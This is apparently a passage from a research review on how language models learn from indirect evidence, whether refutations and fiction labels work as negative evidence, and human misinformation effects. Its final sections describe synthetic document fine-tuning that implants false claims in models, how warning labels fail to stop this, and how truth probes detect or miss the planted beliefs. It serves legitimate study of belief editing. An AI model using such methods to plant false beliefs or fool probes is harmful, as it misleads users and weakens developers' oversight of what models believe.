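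The models in that study had read far more than any person. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, limited the training text to 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker might hear by adolescence. They studied verbs that resist the passive. "One hour was lasted by the meeting" sounds terrible, while "the editor was defenestrated by the writer" is fine, though most people have probably never heard either. Leong and Linzen had English speakers rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs, then measured how much less acceptable each verb was in the passive, for both the speakers and five small models. Across verbs, the correlation between people and models was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a model that could see only the two preceding words. Across individual sentence pairs, the correlation between people and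 the five models was lower, at 0.65.

Leong and Linzen then changed the training text. In one experiment, they made an ordinary verb much rarer in the passive. In another, they replaced the subjects and objects of a verb that resists the passive with those of a verb that allows it, so that the first verb's objects looked more like things the action affects. They also introduced an invented verb and varied how often it occurred and with which words. Frequency and meaning had separate effects, but together they didn't fully explain the difference between "last" and a verb like "drop". The amount of text a person encounters therefore contains enough information to learn these exceptions, and a model apparently uses several parts of that information.

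### Changing how often the competing form appears

Guo and colleagues also tried to show that the competing form causes the avoidance. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences at a time and measured how the gap changed for ten dative verbs that moderately prefer the pattern with "to". Tripling the frequency of the "to" pattern widened the gap by 0.73 bits per word, while making the two patterns equally frequent narrowed it by 0.43. Tripling the frequency of the double-object pattern instead narrowed it by only 0.29. The gap barely changed for ten other verbs, for which the training sentences were balanced.

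They take the difference between 0.73 and 0.29 as a sign of preemption, because established forms should suppress their rivals more than the rivals can weaken them. As they acknowledge, the model had already read many more sentences of the usual kind, so the new sentences may have reinforced an existing preference in one case and worked against it in the other. It is also odd that tripling the rarer pattern narrowed the gap less than equal frequencies did. If a verb takes the two patterns in a ratio of 70 to 30, tripling the rarer one changes the ratio to 70 to 90, so one would expect the gap to narrow more. The paper doesn't explain why it narrowed less.

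Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, raise a more basic objection. The gap is the difference between two surprisals, and the fine-tuning sentences were of the kind that lowers one of them. Suppose "donated the library the books" has a surprisal of 5 bits per word and "donated the books to the library" has 3. If training on more sentences like the second lowers its surprisal to 2, the gap grows from 2 to 3, but the first sentence is as likely as before, so the model hasn't learned to avoid it. Fine-tuning also begins after the model has acquired its preferences, so it can't show where they came from.

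Wang and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch and measured only the surprisal of the bad sentence. The training text was about 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, with every verb reduced to its basic form so that "laughed" and "laughing" counted as the same word. They first confirmed that models trained on all of this text preferred "Tommy make Mary laugh" to "Tommy laugh Mary". The models had the opposite preference for verbs like "hit", so they didn't simply prefer any sentence with "make".

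Then they made two versions of the text for each of six verbs: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For "laugh", one version lacked all 99 sentences like "she made me laugh". The other kept those but lacked 99 other uses of the verb, such as "he laughed" or "she laughed at me". If the models learned by preemption, those trained without "made me laugh" should have given "Tommy laugh Mary" a higher probability than the others did. For most of the verbs, they gave such sentences a lower probability.

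Wang and colleagues conclude that the models treated "made me laugh" as evidence for "laughed me". Many English verbs take both patterns, as in "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". A model that has learned this connection may generalise from one pattern to the other. With "laugh", this leads to the overgeneralisation in Baker's paradox, caused by the sentence that was supposed to preempt it.

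The design doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. The models that kept "made me laugh" lost an equal number of sentences like "she laughed at me", which correct a prediction of "Mary" right after "laugh". Losing them should make "Tommy laugh Mary" more probable even if "made me laugh" has no influence. The result would then be a case of entrenchment. Comparing both groups with models trained on the complete text could help decide between the two explanations.

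To support their own explanation, Wang and colleagues measured how the surprisal of the good and the bad test sentences changed each time a model was trained on a batch of text with "made me laugh" or a similar sentence. The two tended to rise and fall together, whereas preemption predicts that one should fall as the other rises. This counts against preemption, but "Tommy make Mary laugh" and "Tommy laugh Mary" share three words, so almost any change in the model would probably move the surprisal of both in the same direction.

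The conversations also contain only 15 sentences of the type "made her smile" among some five million utterances. When Wang and colleagues removed such sentences for all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, the ungrammatical sentences became somewhat more probable than when they removed the same number of other sentences. They call this abstract preemption, since the evidence against "laughed me" would come from many verbs together. The effect was weak, but it remained for most of the verbs when they removed the sentences only for verbs like "laugh" and kept those for verbs like "boil".

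It shouldn't be very surprising if preemption is hard to find in text-only models. The learners in Samara and colleagues' experiments watched an animation with each sentence, whereas the models had only the transcript.

### Learning from related sentences

Much of the research on models uses "indirect evidence" in a different sense, to mean sentences that help a model learn a construction they don't contain. These sentences are present in the text, so they are positive evidence about something else, like the phrases about place from which Yang thinks children learn how to use "asleep". They can still help a model reject ungrammatical sentences.

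In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied unusual phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun. They trained models on 100 million words and tested whether the models scored such phrases higher than four faulty versions, including "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". A model had to score the correct phrase above all four, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. The models succeeded about 70% of the time. When Misra and Mahowald removed from the training data all 2,448 examples they could find and trained new models, these still succeeded 47% of the time.

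The models seem to have learned the construction from related expressions. They gave it a lower probability when Misra and Mahowald removed not only the construction itself from the training text but also expressions such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single unit. Removing an equally large random part of the text had less effect. Even models that had never read the construction gave a lower probability to "a blue five pencils", which people also dislike, where the adjective describes each pencil rather than the whole amount. They can't have learned this from which adjectives were absent from the construction, because their training text contained no examples of it.

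Yao and colleagues found something similar for dative patterns. English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, as in "gave it to the boy who had signed up for the class" rather than the double object "gave the boy who had signed up for the class it". In models trained on ordinary text, the correlation between relative length and preference for the double object was −0.43, with negative numbers meaning shorter phrases first. It weakened to −0.24 when the researchers removed datives from the training text. When they kept the datives but switched every one to the other pattern, the preference disappeared (0.03) but didn't reverse. They also trained models on text without datives in which they had rearranged whole sentences to put long phrases first, and these models lost the preference or reversed it. So part of a model's preference in datives comes from how English orders phrases elsewhere.

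Abhinav Patil and colleagues tested this more broadly in 2024, using a method called filtered corpus training. For each of a range of grammatical patterns, they removed the sentences containing it from the training text and trained new models on the rest. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which includes a chapter on the method, reports that the removal had little effect on the models' grammatical judgments. This shows that the remaining text contained useful evidence, but not which sentences provided it.

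In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those sentences. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 of the same patterns. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training sentence counted slightly more. Roughly, the method compares the parameter change that a training sentence produces with the change that would make the model prefer more of the grammatical test sentences. A training sentence gets a high score if the two changes point in the same direction.

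For each pattern, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that contained it, took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, and trained new models without those 60,000. They also trained models without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more in every case, by between 3 and 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. They measured accuracy on test pairs they hadn't used to choose the sentences.

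It is easy to see why some of the sentences were influential. The test pairs for one pattern measure whether a model prefers "themselves" or "itself" in a sentence like "a lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same agreement between subject and pronoun without the relative clause. Overall, the influential sentences shared parts of the relevant structure much more often than the random ones did. Some influential sentences were almost direct evidence. "Those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun only because "products" wasn't on the test's list of nouns.

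The largest drops in accuracy are less convincing than the smaller ones. On pairs such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen", the models scored 51% after the random removal, about chance, and 6% after the removal of influential sentences. A model that had only lost its evidence should guess. At 6%, the models chose the ungrammatical sentence almost every time, so the remaining text must have favored the wrong answer. Dai and colleagues accept that for patterns the models never learned well, the removal may only change which sentences they favor in the test's particular templates. One of the smaller drops was in agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, where accuracy fell from 94% to 86%.

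These studies all suggest that models generalise well from related sentences, but Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found much weaker generalisation. They added sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia, so they knew exactly how often each invented word appeared in the training data. In a test of whether a new name goes with "herself" or "himself" in "has devoted herself", for example, some models had been trained on that very sentence up to 100 times. Others had been trained on sentences that used the name in the same structure, like "is painting herself", or that gave only a hint, like "judges her work".

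The models learned from the identical sentences, although they needed many repetitions for some patterns. They failed to learn certain patterns even from sentences with the same structure but some different words. Sentences that gave only a hint of the pattern rarely helped.

Part of the contrast may come from the smaller amount of training text and from the type of model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. But the tasks also differed. A model learning "a beautiful five days" can draw on tens of thousands of related phrases, all containing familiar words, whereas Oba and colleagues tested what a model can learn about one new word from at most 100 sentences. Baker's paradox is mostly about single words, such as "donate" and "say", so the models' poor result on this second task is probably more relevant. The good correlations for dative verbs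 and passives come from verbs that appeared in training much more often or in more varied contexts.

### What models can show about children

If a model learns to avoid "one hour was lasted by the meeting" from 100 million words without any correction, then the text contains enough information for a learner without built-in rules about English verbs to do so. This weakens any argument that children must be born knowing such rules because nothing they hear could teach them. It doesn't show that children learn in the same way, because transformers, the type of network in all these experiments, have their own learning biases, and nobody knows how closely these resemble a child's.

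The comparison is also less fair than the number of words suggests. Leong and Linzen's models could go through their text up to 50 times, Dai and colleagues' models 40 times, and Misra and Mahowald's up to 20 times. Twenty passes through 100 million words amount to two billion words of training, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Wikipedia and web pages recommended by Reddit users also differ from the language children grow up with. The conversations Wang and colleagues used are more realistic, but they come from many families, so no single child heard them all.

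Failures are even harder to interpret. A child who hears "she made me laugh" can usually see who did what to whom, and may guess what the speaker meant. If a model without this information shows no preemption, the transcript alone is probably not enough for that kind of model. A larger model, or one that also received descriptions of the scene, might do better.

Experiments on models are perhaps most useful for suggesting what to test on people, as Misra and Kim argue in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024). Their models' behavior led them to predict that a child's willingness to use a new verb in the other dative pattern will depend on the kinds of nouns the child first heard with it, and more on the noun right after the verb than on the second. Researchers could test this with invented verbs like Conwell and Demuth's "pilked".

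Wang and colleagues propose a similar test of abstract preemption. Learners of an invented language would hear the equivalent of "made her laugh" with several verbs but never with the test verb. If they still avoided the equivalent of "laughed her" with the test verb, then most studies of children would have missed part of the evidence learners use, because those studies relied on counts of how often each verb appears in its own competing phrase.

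## Is a refutation or a fiction label negative evidence?

Language models can learn to avoid "one hour was lasted by the meeting" without corrections, partly because people almost never write such sentences. False sentences are much more common. But people also write about falsehoods, and a fact-check is somewhat like the explicit correction that parents seldom give when children make grammatical mistakes.

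A parent who answers "mouses" with "mice" is recasting the child's own words, whereas a fact-checker is responding to a politician or a viral post. During pretraining the model has made no claim for anyone to correct, and it learns to predict the fact-check like any other text. So a refutation isn't direct negative evidence in the way a recast is. It is an example of what fact-checkers write, and it can teach a model that a claim is false only if the model learns what a denial implies about the claim.

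### What training does with a denied claim

Suppose the training text contains "It is a myth that vaccines cause autism". Training on this rightly makes "autism" more likely after "It is a myth that vaccines cause". But it may also make "autism" more likely after "Vaccines cause" alone.

This depends on how similarly the network represents the two contexts. In its last layer, a typical network computes the score of a token y in a context c from two lists of numbers:

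z_y(c) = w_y · h(c).

Here h(c) summarises the context, w_y belongs to the token, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A training step on y adds η(1 − p_y) times h(c) to w_y. In another context c′, the token's score then changes by

η(1 − p_y) × (h(c) · h(c′)).

If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the denial strengthens the myth about as much as an endorsement would. If h(c) · h(c′) is zero, the denial leaves the myth's score in the bare statement unchanged, and if it is negative, the denial lowers that score. The calculation ignores changes in earlier layers, which also alter h, but it shows that any protection against strengthening the myth has to come from how the network represents the two contexts.

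The wording of the denial also matters. "Vaccines do not cause autism" differs from "Vaccines cause autism" right after the first word, so training on it lowers the probability of "cause" after "Vaccines". In the same way, "she explained the story to him" counts as evidence against "she explained him the story". But lowering the probability of "cause" also makes the true sentence "Vaccines cause soreness" less likely.

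Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers questions and draws conclusions as if the claim were true. A high probability for "autism" after "Vaccines cause" wouldn't show that the model believes vaccines cause autism, since anyone who knows the myth would guess that word.

Some fact-checks come closer to Gold's labels because they state a claim and then rate it, for example as "False". The model has to predict the rating after the claim, and if it gives "True" a high probability, training lowers that probability. These ratings seem fairly consistent. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found, after some adjustment, only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims. But fact-checkers tend to choose doubtful claims, so a model could get many of the ratings right by always predicting "False", without learning much about any particular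 claim.

### Denials, labels, stories and silence

Refutations are only one of the ways in which text can bear on a false claim.

| Treatment of the claim | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Denial within the sentence | "Vaccines do not cause autism" | The writer considers the claim false |
| Label on the whole document | A paper marked "Retracted" | Something in the document is unreliable, but perhaps not this claim |
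| Fictional frame | "Holmes lives in Baker Street", in a detective story | The claim holds in the story |
| Silence | Nobody writes that a certain mayor owns a cello | Almost nothing |

A label on a document is less precise than a denial because it doesn't specify which claims are false. A retracted medical paper, for example, may still give the correct dose of a common drug. The label may also be far from the claim. Developers usually cut long documents into pieces for training, so a model may be trained on the ninth chapter of a novel without the title page that identifies it as fiction. If the label comes after the claim, the model predicts the claim's words without it.

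The absence of a statement is usually much weaker evidence that it is false than the absence of a construction is that it is ungrammatical. As with "donate", the strength of the evidence depends on q, how often people would say the missing thing if it were true or grammatical. For a verb and a common sentence pattern, q can be fairly large. But if a mayor owned a cello, perhaps one article in a million about the town would mention it, so ten thousand articles that don't mention a cello favour "no cello" by only about 1.01 to 1. If the claim is that someone murdered the mayor, q is close to one, and a handful of articles that don't mention the murder are strong evidence against it.

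The absence of a false statement also helps a learner reject it when a true statement appears in its place. Writers who name the capital of Australia nearly always write "Canberra" where "Sydney" would have fitted the sentence, which is much like preemption. But for many myths, the only true alternative is a denial. Vaccines don't cause autism, for example, but people rarely write this except where the myth has already spread.

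### Truth in fiction

The philosopher David Lewis's influential account of sentences about fiction, *Truth in fiction* (1978), treats "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". To decide whether the longer sentence is true, we consider the possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, in which someone tells the stories as known fact. We keep only those that differ least from our world, or from the world as the author's community believed it to be. The sentence is true if Holmes lives in Baker Street in those worlds.

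A fiction label is therefore different from a denial, because "In the story, A" implies nothing about whether A is true in the real world. Whatever the stories don't change is also the same in the closest worlds as in the real one. In the Holmes stories, London is in England and people need oxygen, whether or not Arthur Conan Doyle mentions it. A learner that took "a novel" to mean "everything here is false" would therefore reject many true claims.

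A learner would do better to give less weight to what a story presents as fact, though how much less depends on the story. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis points out that an author and readers may share an understanding that the general facts in a story match what the author believes. Readers can then learn from the story, but they will also learn the author's mistakes.

Statements about fiction usually omit the words "in the story". In Lewis's account, a storyteller normally pretends to be passing on knowledge, so a novelist writes about Holmes much as a biographer would write about a real detective. People also omit the words in ordinary talk. *Telling the Tale* (2020) gives the example of a quiz that asks whether it is true that Holmes lived on Baker Street. The correct answer is "true", but a naive tourist who asks the same thing outside the Underground station should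 be told that Holmes never existed. A learner who answers both correctly must be using the situation, because the sentence is the same.

Predicting fiction well also requires a model to retain the content of stories. Lewis imagines a tale about a dragon called Scrulch and argues that readers may use what they know of other dragon stories to conclude that Scrulch breathes fire. The same knowledge helps a model predict the next page of the tale. Training therefore encourages the model to use "dragons breathe fire" in the right places rather than discard it.

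Frames can also be nested. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. The boasts are lies in the story, so a listener who knows only that the song is fiction would wrongly conclude that Dave is the best in that story. Lewis admits he has no analysis of how pretending to pretend differs from simply pretending.

### How much labelled text there is

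Researchers know little about how much of language models' training data is fiction. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Creative writing, which covers stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the collection, or nearly 4 billion tokens. The share depends heavily on how developers filter the text. One popular quality filter reduced it to 1.3%, and another raised it to 5.4%.

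Even these figures depend on a classifier, because web pages carry no standard mark for fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive AI-written stories, used its own classifier to find fiction in the training data of the open model OLMo 3. On a test in which half the passages were fiction, the classifier found 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it flagged were nonfiction. If a collection were 2% fiction and the error rates were the same, more than nine in ten flagged passages would be nonfiction. Ordinary web pages are presumably easier to tell from stories than the nonfiction in that test, so the real share should be lower.

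*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) scores about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open dataset of about 3 trillion tokens, for features such as conflict, emotion and sense of place. The scores measure storytelling rather than fiction, since a true account of a job interview can score highly.

None of the formats used by Wettig and colleagues is for fact-checks, so they can't be used to measure how common refutations are. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact. If these average 1,000 tokens each, they would make up less than one token in 100,000 of a collection the size of Dolma. But journalists, doctors and forum users write many more refutations, and estimates that include these exist for a few medical claims.

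Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, chose 12 disputed or debunked claims and searched for documents that mention both terms each claim links, such as "vaccines" and "autism". A language model then judged whether each of up to 100 documents per claim supported or opposed it. The table shows some of the estimates for Dolma, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

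| Claim | Documents in support | Support among documents that take a side | Implied number against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% | 100,000 |
| Ivermectin works against Covid | 27,000 | 30% | 63,000 |
| 5G causes Covid | 7,000 | 13% | 47,000 |
| Fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 3,200 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% | 7,900 |
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 330 | 66% | 170 |

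These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that refutations concentrate on famous myths. Few writers in Dolma support magnet therapy, and even fewer argue against it.

Refutations can also be wrong. Of the documents that took a side on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective against measles, 17% were against it. Gold's learner receives only correct labels, but a language model that treated every denial on the web as correct would assign a lower probability to the claim that this vaccine is safe and effective.

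### Would predicting text teach a model to tell true from false?

There is a plausible argument that pretraining should teach models to make good use of all this:

1. What a writer says next depends on whether the writer endorses the claim just mentioned.
2. A model that keeps track of endorsement therefore predicts the text better.
3. Training rewards better prediction, so it favours models that keep track.

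What a writer says after a claim clearly depends on whether they endorse it. Someone who believes that vaccines cause autism will give different advice from someone who has just called that a myth. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) offers some experimental support. When a language model was given relevant evidence, false claims were less predictable to it than true ones. But this may only reflect how well each claim matched the evidence supplied. With fabricated evidence, a true claim might have been less predictable.

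Tracking whether a text endorses a claim improves prediction, but the improvement can be tiny. Suppose half the articles on vaccines and autism endorse the link and half deny it, and that 95% of the denials but only 5% of the endorsements end by recommending vaccination. A model that ignores endorsement has to give the recommendation a probability of one half, so its average surprisal is 0.69 nats. A model that tracks endorsement can reduce this to 0.20. If the recommendation comes up once in an article of 1,000 tokens, and such articles are one in 100,000, the reduction is about 5 billionths of a nat per token over the whole collection. For one myth, this would have little effect on training. But the total benefit is much larger, because the same skill helps with product reviews, court reports and every other text in which people report views they don't share.

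Training also rewards any shortcut that gives the same predictions. Words like "hoax" and "experts" tend to occur together, and a model could use this pattern without identifying which claim the writer denies. The shortcut fails on a sentence such as "The vaccine does not cause autism, but it can cause a mild fever", where the writer denies one claim and endorses another.

Current models clearly do better than this. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, used a model to extract claims from Wikipedia articles on misconceptions and conspiracy theories and restate them as if they were true. This requires separating a claim from the writer's opinion of it. So the argument seems sound as far as it goes, and predicting text does seem to lead models to keep track of who endorses what within a document.

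### From following a text to believing the right things

The prediction objective doesn't require a model to judge a claim correctly when the claim appears without the surrounding article. A model can continue a post on an anti-vaccine forum and a hospital leaflet with contradictory claims, and both continuations can be excellent predictions.

Conan Doyle puts Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. Lewis came to prefer the view that each claim is true in the stories, although it isn't true in them that Watson has both wounds. A good predictor of the web could treat contradictory claims in the same way, predicting each in its own context without choosing between them. Similarly, *Believe It or Not* (2025) found in fine-tuning experiments that models easily recognised a disclaimer when asked about it, yet training on the false documents could still strengthen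 their belief in the content.

If a model has learned only how people talk, it should answer a question the way people usually answer questions like it, so the wording will matter. People who ask how something works mostly believe that it does, and so do many of those who answer them. Jia and colleagues tested four general-purpose chat models with direct questions such as "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?" The models denied the disputed claim in 85% of their answers. When the question took the claim for granted ("How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"), they denied it in only 54% and supported it in 31%.

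The same study provides weak evidence that refutations in the training text help. Across the 12 claims, the share of documents supporting a claim correlated at 0.28 with how far the models went along with it, while the raw number of supporting documents correlated at −0.20. If only endorsements mattered, the raw number should have predicted this better. None of the three models with public training data denied the claims about fluoride and magnet therapy, which had the highest support shares. But with only 12 claims, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. Developers are also most likely to cover famous myths in post-training.

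*TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on questions that invite "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because people often write them. It found the large models of the time much less truthful than people and described these failures as "unlikely to be solved by scaling up models", so the outlook for pretraining alone seemed poor. Today's leading chatbots readily reject well-known misconceptions when asked about them directly, and even the small models in Jia and colleagues' study usually did. But all of these models had gone through post-training, so their success doesn't show that the refutations in their pretraining data were enough.

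Pretraining might still favour accurate beliefs for reasons besides refutations. For example, false claims tend to appear together, which could help a model separate them from true ones.

### How people handle corrected claims

People don't always believe a correction they understand, either. One difficulty is the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer because we have met it before. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After adjusting for bias in small studies, they found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose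 with the number of repetitions.

The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. Hassan and Barber note that ease and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. This habit is reasonable for a reader as long as true statements are the ones people repeat most.

Information about whether a specific statement is true can overcome the tendency of repetition to make it seem truer. The effect of repetition was 0.43 when people had no indication of whether a statement was true. It was −0.18 when they learned during the first part of the experiment that the statement was false, for example because it came from an unreliable source or because they received feedback, so repetition then made the statement seem slightly less true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. The effect was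 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one.

It is less clear whether a simple "false" label works. Ye and colleagues report a figure of 0.04 for such labels, compared with −1.12 for feedback given after a delay. The 0.04 could be the truth effect that remained, which would mean labels almost eliminated it, or the change that labels made, which would mean they had almost no effect. The second reading seems more likely, because the figures for all the kinds of cue average about −0.68, close to the overall difference of −0.66 between false cues and no cues. The figure for labels rests on only five results.

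Another difficulty is that people who have accepted a claim often still rely on it after hearing that it was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report attributes the fire to carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws this. When asked what could have caused the explosions, people often still mention flammable materials. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* says that the correction typically reduces people's reliance on the false cause, but often not to the level of people who never read about it.

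Forgetting doesn't fully explain the continued-influence effect. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, the false cause can still affect people's reasoning when they demonstrably remember the correction, or when they have been warned about the effect beforehand. But *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found the effect only for negative misinformation, not for positive. Corrections reduced the impact of both equally, but the negative messages had affected attitudes more to begin with.

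A model that reads a document with a warning at the top is most comparable to people who learn that a statement is false when they first meet it. A model that recognises the disclaimer but comes to believe the document anyway also resembles people who remember the correction and still blame the flammable liquids, but those people first read the false cause as fact and had to revise an explanation, while the model reads the warning before the claim. Among people who were told from the start that a statement was false, repetition slightly reduced belief. If models treated labels as those people treated their cues, training on clearly labelled falsehoods should do little harm.

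## Training models on false text that is labelled or corrected

People who learn at the outset that a statement is false don't seem to believe it more when they encounter it again. To test whether language models do the same, researchers have trained them on thousands of documents written to present an invented claim as fact, each with a warning attached. Stewart Slocum and colleagues describe a large set of such experiments in *Believe It or Not*. They mainly wanted to find out whether developers could deliberately change what a model believes, so they started with documents without warnings.

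### Implanting a false claim

Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, begins with a description of a world in which the claim is true. One claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises documents of those kinds. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict this text. They repeated the process separately for each of 24 claims in four grades of plausibility.

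| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the end of the model's training data | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Events after the end of its training data | 5 | A 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed |

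For the last grade, Slocum and colleagues took surprising real events and used versions in which they didn't happen. The published list doesn't quite fit this description, since it includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which did happen. The model had no earlier knowledge of these events, so this grade tests how it adopts new claims rather than how it gives up old ones.

The researchers tested the model in several ways besides asking about the claim. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false and to answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

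The fine-tuned models used the false claims in tasks that never mentioned them, and mostly kept to them when challenged, except for some of the egregious ones. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text. Models that had only read a persuasive prompt also applied the claims widely, but often abandoned them under pressure. Longer reasoning made little difference. A smaller reasoning model that reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens changed its position in at most 10% of cases.

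Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question.

The apparent credibility of the documents had little effect on whether models believed them. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the models believed the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Belief depended more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Using more varied documents also made the model more likely to apply the claim in distant contexts, such as the maintenance budget. These results don't rule out that a model could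 learn to trust one source over another, because nothing in the documents showed which sources were reliable.

### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief inside the models. They trained a truth probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a company was an airline, and applied it to answers about the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false, except for the most egregious claims.

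The standard probe gave much the same result for the models that had only read a prompt, although those models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A probe classifying a false claim as true therefore isn't good evidence that the model has a lasting belief in it.

A second test, which they call adversarial probing, was stricter. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a model with 8 billion parameters, using the same kind of documents for both, and added 20 ordinary facts. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Without the implanted true claims, the probe could have succeeded just by detecting that a topic came from synthetic documents.

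The adversarial probes identified most of the false claims. They missed all the claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues interpret these misses as a sign that the model represents the most plausible claims in the same way as real knowledge.

The claims that the probes did catch are harder to interpret. When the researchers broke one probe down into simpler features, some features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web pages do, presumably because their writer was presenting odd claims as discoveries. The probe may have detected this wording rather than disbelief in the model, an example of a general difficulty with truth probes.

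However, internal measures and behaviour can agree quite well. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers placed 80 false claims inside a "facts" tag in the prompt. The original model's activations showed a clear signal of falsity, and the model still held the claim after two rebuttals in only 0.6% of conversations. In models trained with such tags, the signal almost disappeared, and they held the claim in 47% to 55% of conversations.

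Implanting one falsehood may also affect how a model represents unrelated statements. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, reports probe scores for 40 plainly true or false statements in a model with 8 billion parameters. The average gap between scores for true and false statements fell from 0.88 before training to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on one of three false claims. It stayed the same after training on travel bookings or ordinary conversations. Training on maths problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so the cause may be unusual training text in general rather than falsehood.

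### A warning on every document

To test warnings, Slocum and colleagues put the same notice at the top of every false document. It described the text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" and gave the purpose as "to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the claim and identified which parts were false.

Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised the warning and classified the documents as false. A more conspicuous notice, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", didn't reduce belief in the plausible claims either. Warnings in synthetic conversations gave the same result, whether they came at the start of the user's message or the assistant's reply.

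This is quite different from the results with people. Slocum and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may not use its ability to recognise false documents while it is training on them, or it may recognise them and absorb the content anyway. The original model rated most of the documents as obviously synthetic even without a warning, yet still learned from them, which fits both explanations equally well.

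The result is less surprising given how training works. The short notice is 16 words, and the roughly 500 tokens after it read exactly as they would if the writer endorsed the claim, so remembering the notice barely helps the model predict them. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to represent the labelled claim differently from an unlabelled one, and only such a difference could keep training from strengthening the claim.

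A real fact-check is different because the writer repeatedly points out that the claim is false, which affects the wording throughout. The experiment is therefore better evidence about labels on whole documents than about refutations.

### Pretending that the claim is true

One kind of label did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which the assistant's answers fitted the false claim. Each conversation began with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that described the invented world, called the description "a FALSE set of facts", and told the model "you must pretend as if these facts are true". When the researchers removed this prompt after training, the model answered normally and didn't believe the claims in any of the four grades.

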